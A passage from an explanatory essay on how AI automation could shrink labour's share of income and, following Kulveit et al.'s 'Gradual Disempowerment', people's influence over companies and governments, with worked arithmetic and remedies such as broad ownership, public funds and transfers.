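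Workers can earn more even as labour's share of total income falls. If total income grows by 5 percent and pay by 3 percent, labour's share falls from 50 to about 49 percent. Workers' influence relative to owners still shrinks, because owners' incomes have grown faster.

A much larger shift could leave people richer and less influential at the same time. Suppose that half of all income comes from work and half from property, and that the poorer half of households receives 20 percent of the income from work and 1 percent of the income from property. Its share of all income is then 10.5 percent. If AI reduced labour's part to a fifth, the share would fall to 4.8 percent:

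0.20 × 20 + 0.01 × 80 = 4.8.

If the economy also tripled in size, these households would have 37 percent more money than before. But companies would have less reason to design products for them, because their share of the market would have fallen by more than half.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) takes this reasoning much further. It argues that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at people's work, competition pushes each organisation to use less human labour. Workers then lose the leverage they had from being able to strike or resign, and their spending matters less as their share of total income shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied, as is true of some oil-rich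 governments.

In Kulveit's account, people could lose their influence without an AI rebellion or a coup. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to vote themselves a larger share. Each step might look like ordinary progress, and the loss could become permanent before most people noticed it.

Companies' need for customers may not prevent most people from becoming poor. A company that sells only to ordinary households does need them to have money, but others can sell to wealthy people, governments and each other, and Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses. Companies could also shrink their own market without any of them wanting to, because each employer saves the whole wage when it replaces a worker but loses only a tiny part of that worker's spending.

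People may also find new work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. If customers still prefer human nurses or teachers, wages in those jobs could rise with the rest of the economy. Kulveit's argument is about AI that can replace people in nearly all work, and no data from 2026 can show whether that will happen.

Broader ownership would deal with the problem more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a property-owning democracy, which keeps markets but spreads productive property more equally. If the poorer half of households received 20 percent of income from property and 20 percent of income from work, its share of all income would stay at 20 percent however far wages fell. A public fund like Norway's, or the one Sanders wants to create using shares in AI companies, could provide some of this income without requiring poor households to save.

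Owning shares would give people little control over a lab whose founders hold most of the votes. It would mainly give them money to spend, and if a public fund held the shares for them, its managers would still have to decide how to vote.

Taxes and cash payments could have a similar effect on spending. In the example, transferring 5.7 percent of national income to the poorer half would bring its share back to 10.5 percent. Voters would then decide how money is distributed and markets would respond to how people spend it, as Buchanan intended with his two-step solution. But if Kulveit is right, voters may find this harder to achieve once governments and companies no longer depend on their work. That is a reason to set up public funds or transfers early, while workers still have this leverage.

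Equal incomes would make markets a fairer guide to which AI products people want, but an individual customer still couldn't buy slower AI research for herself.
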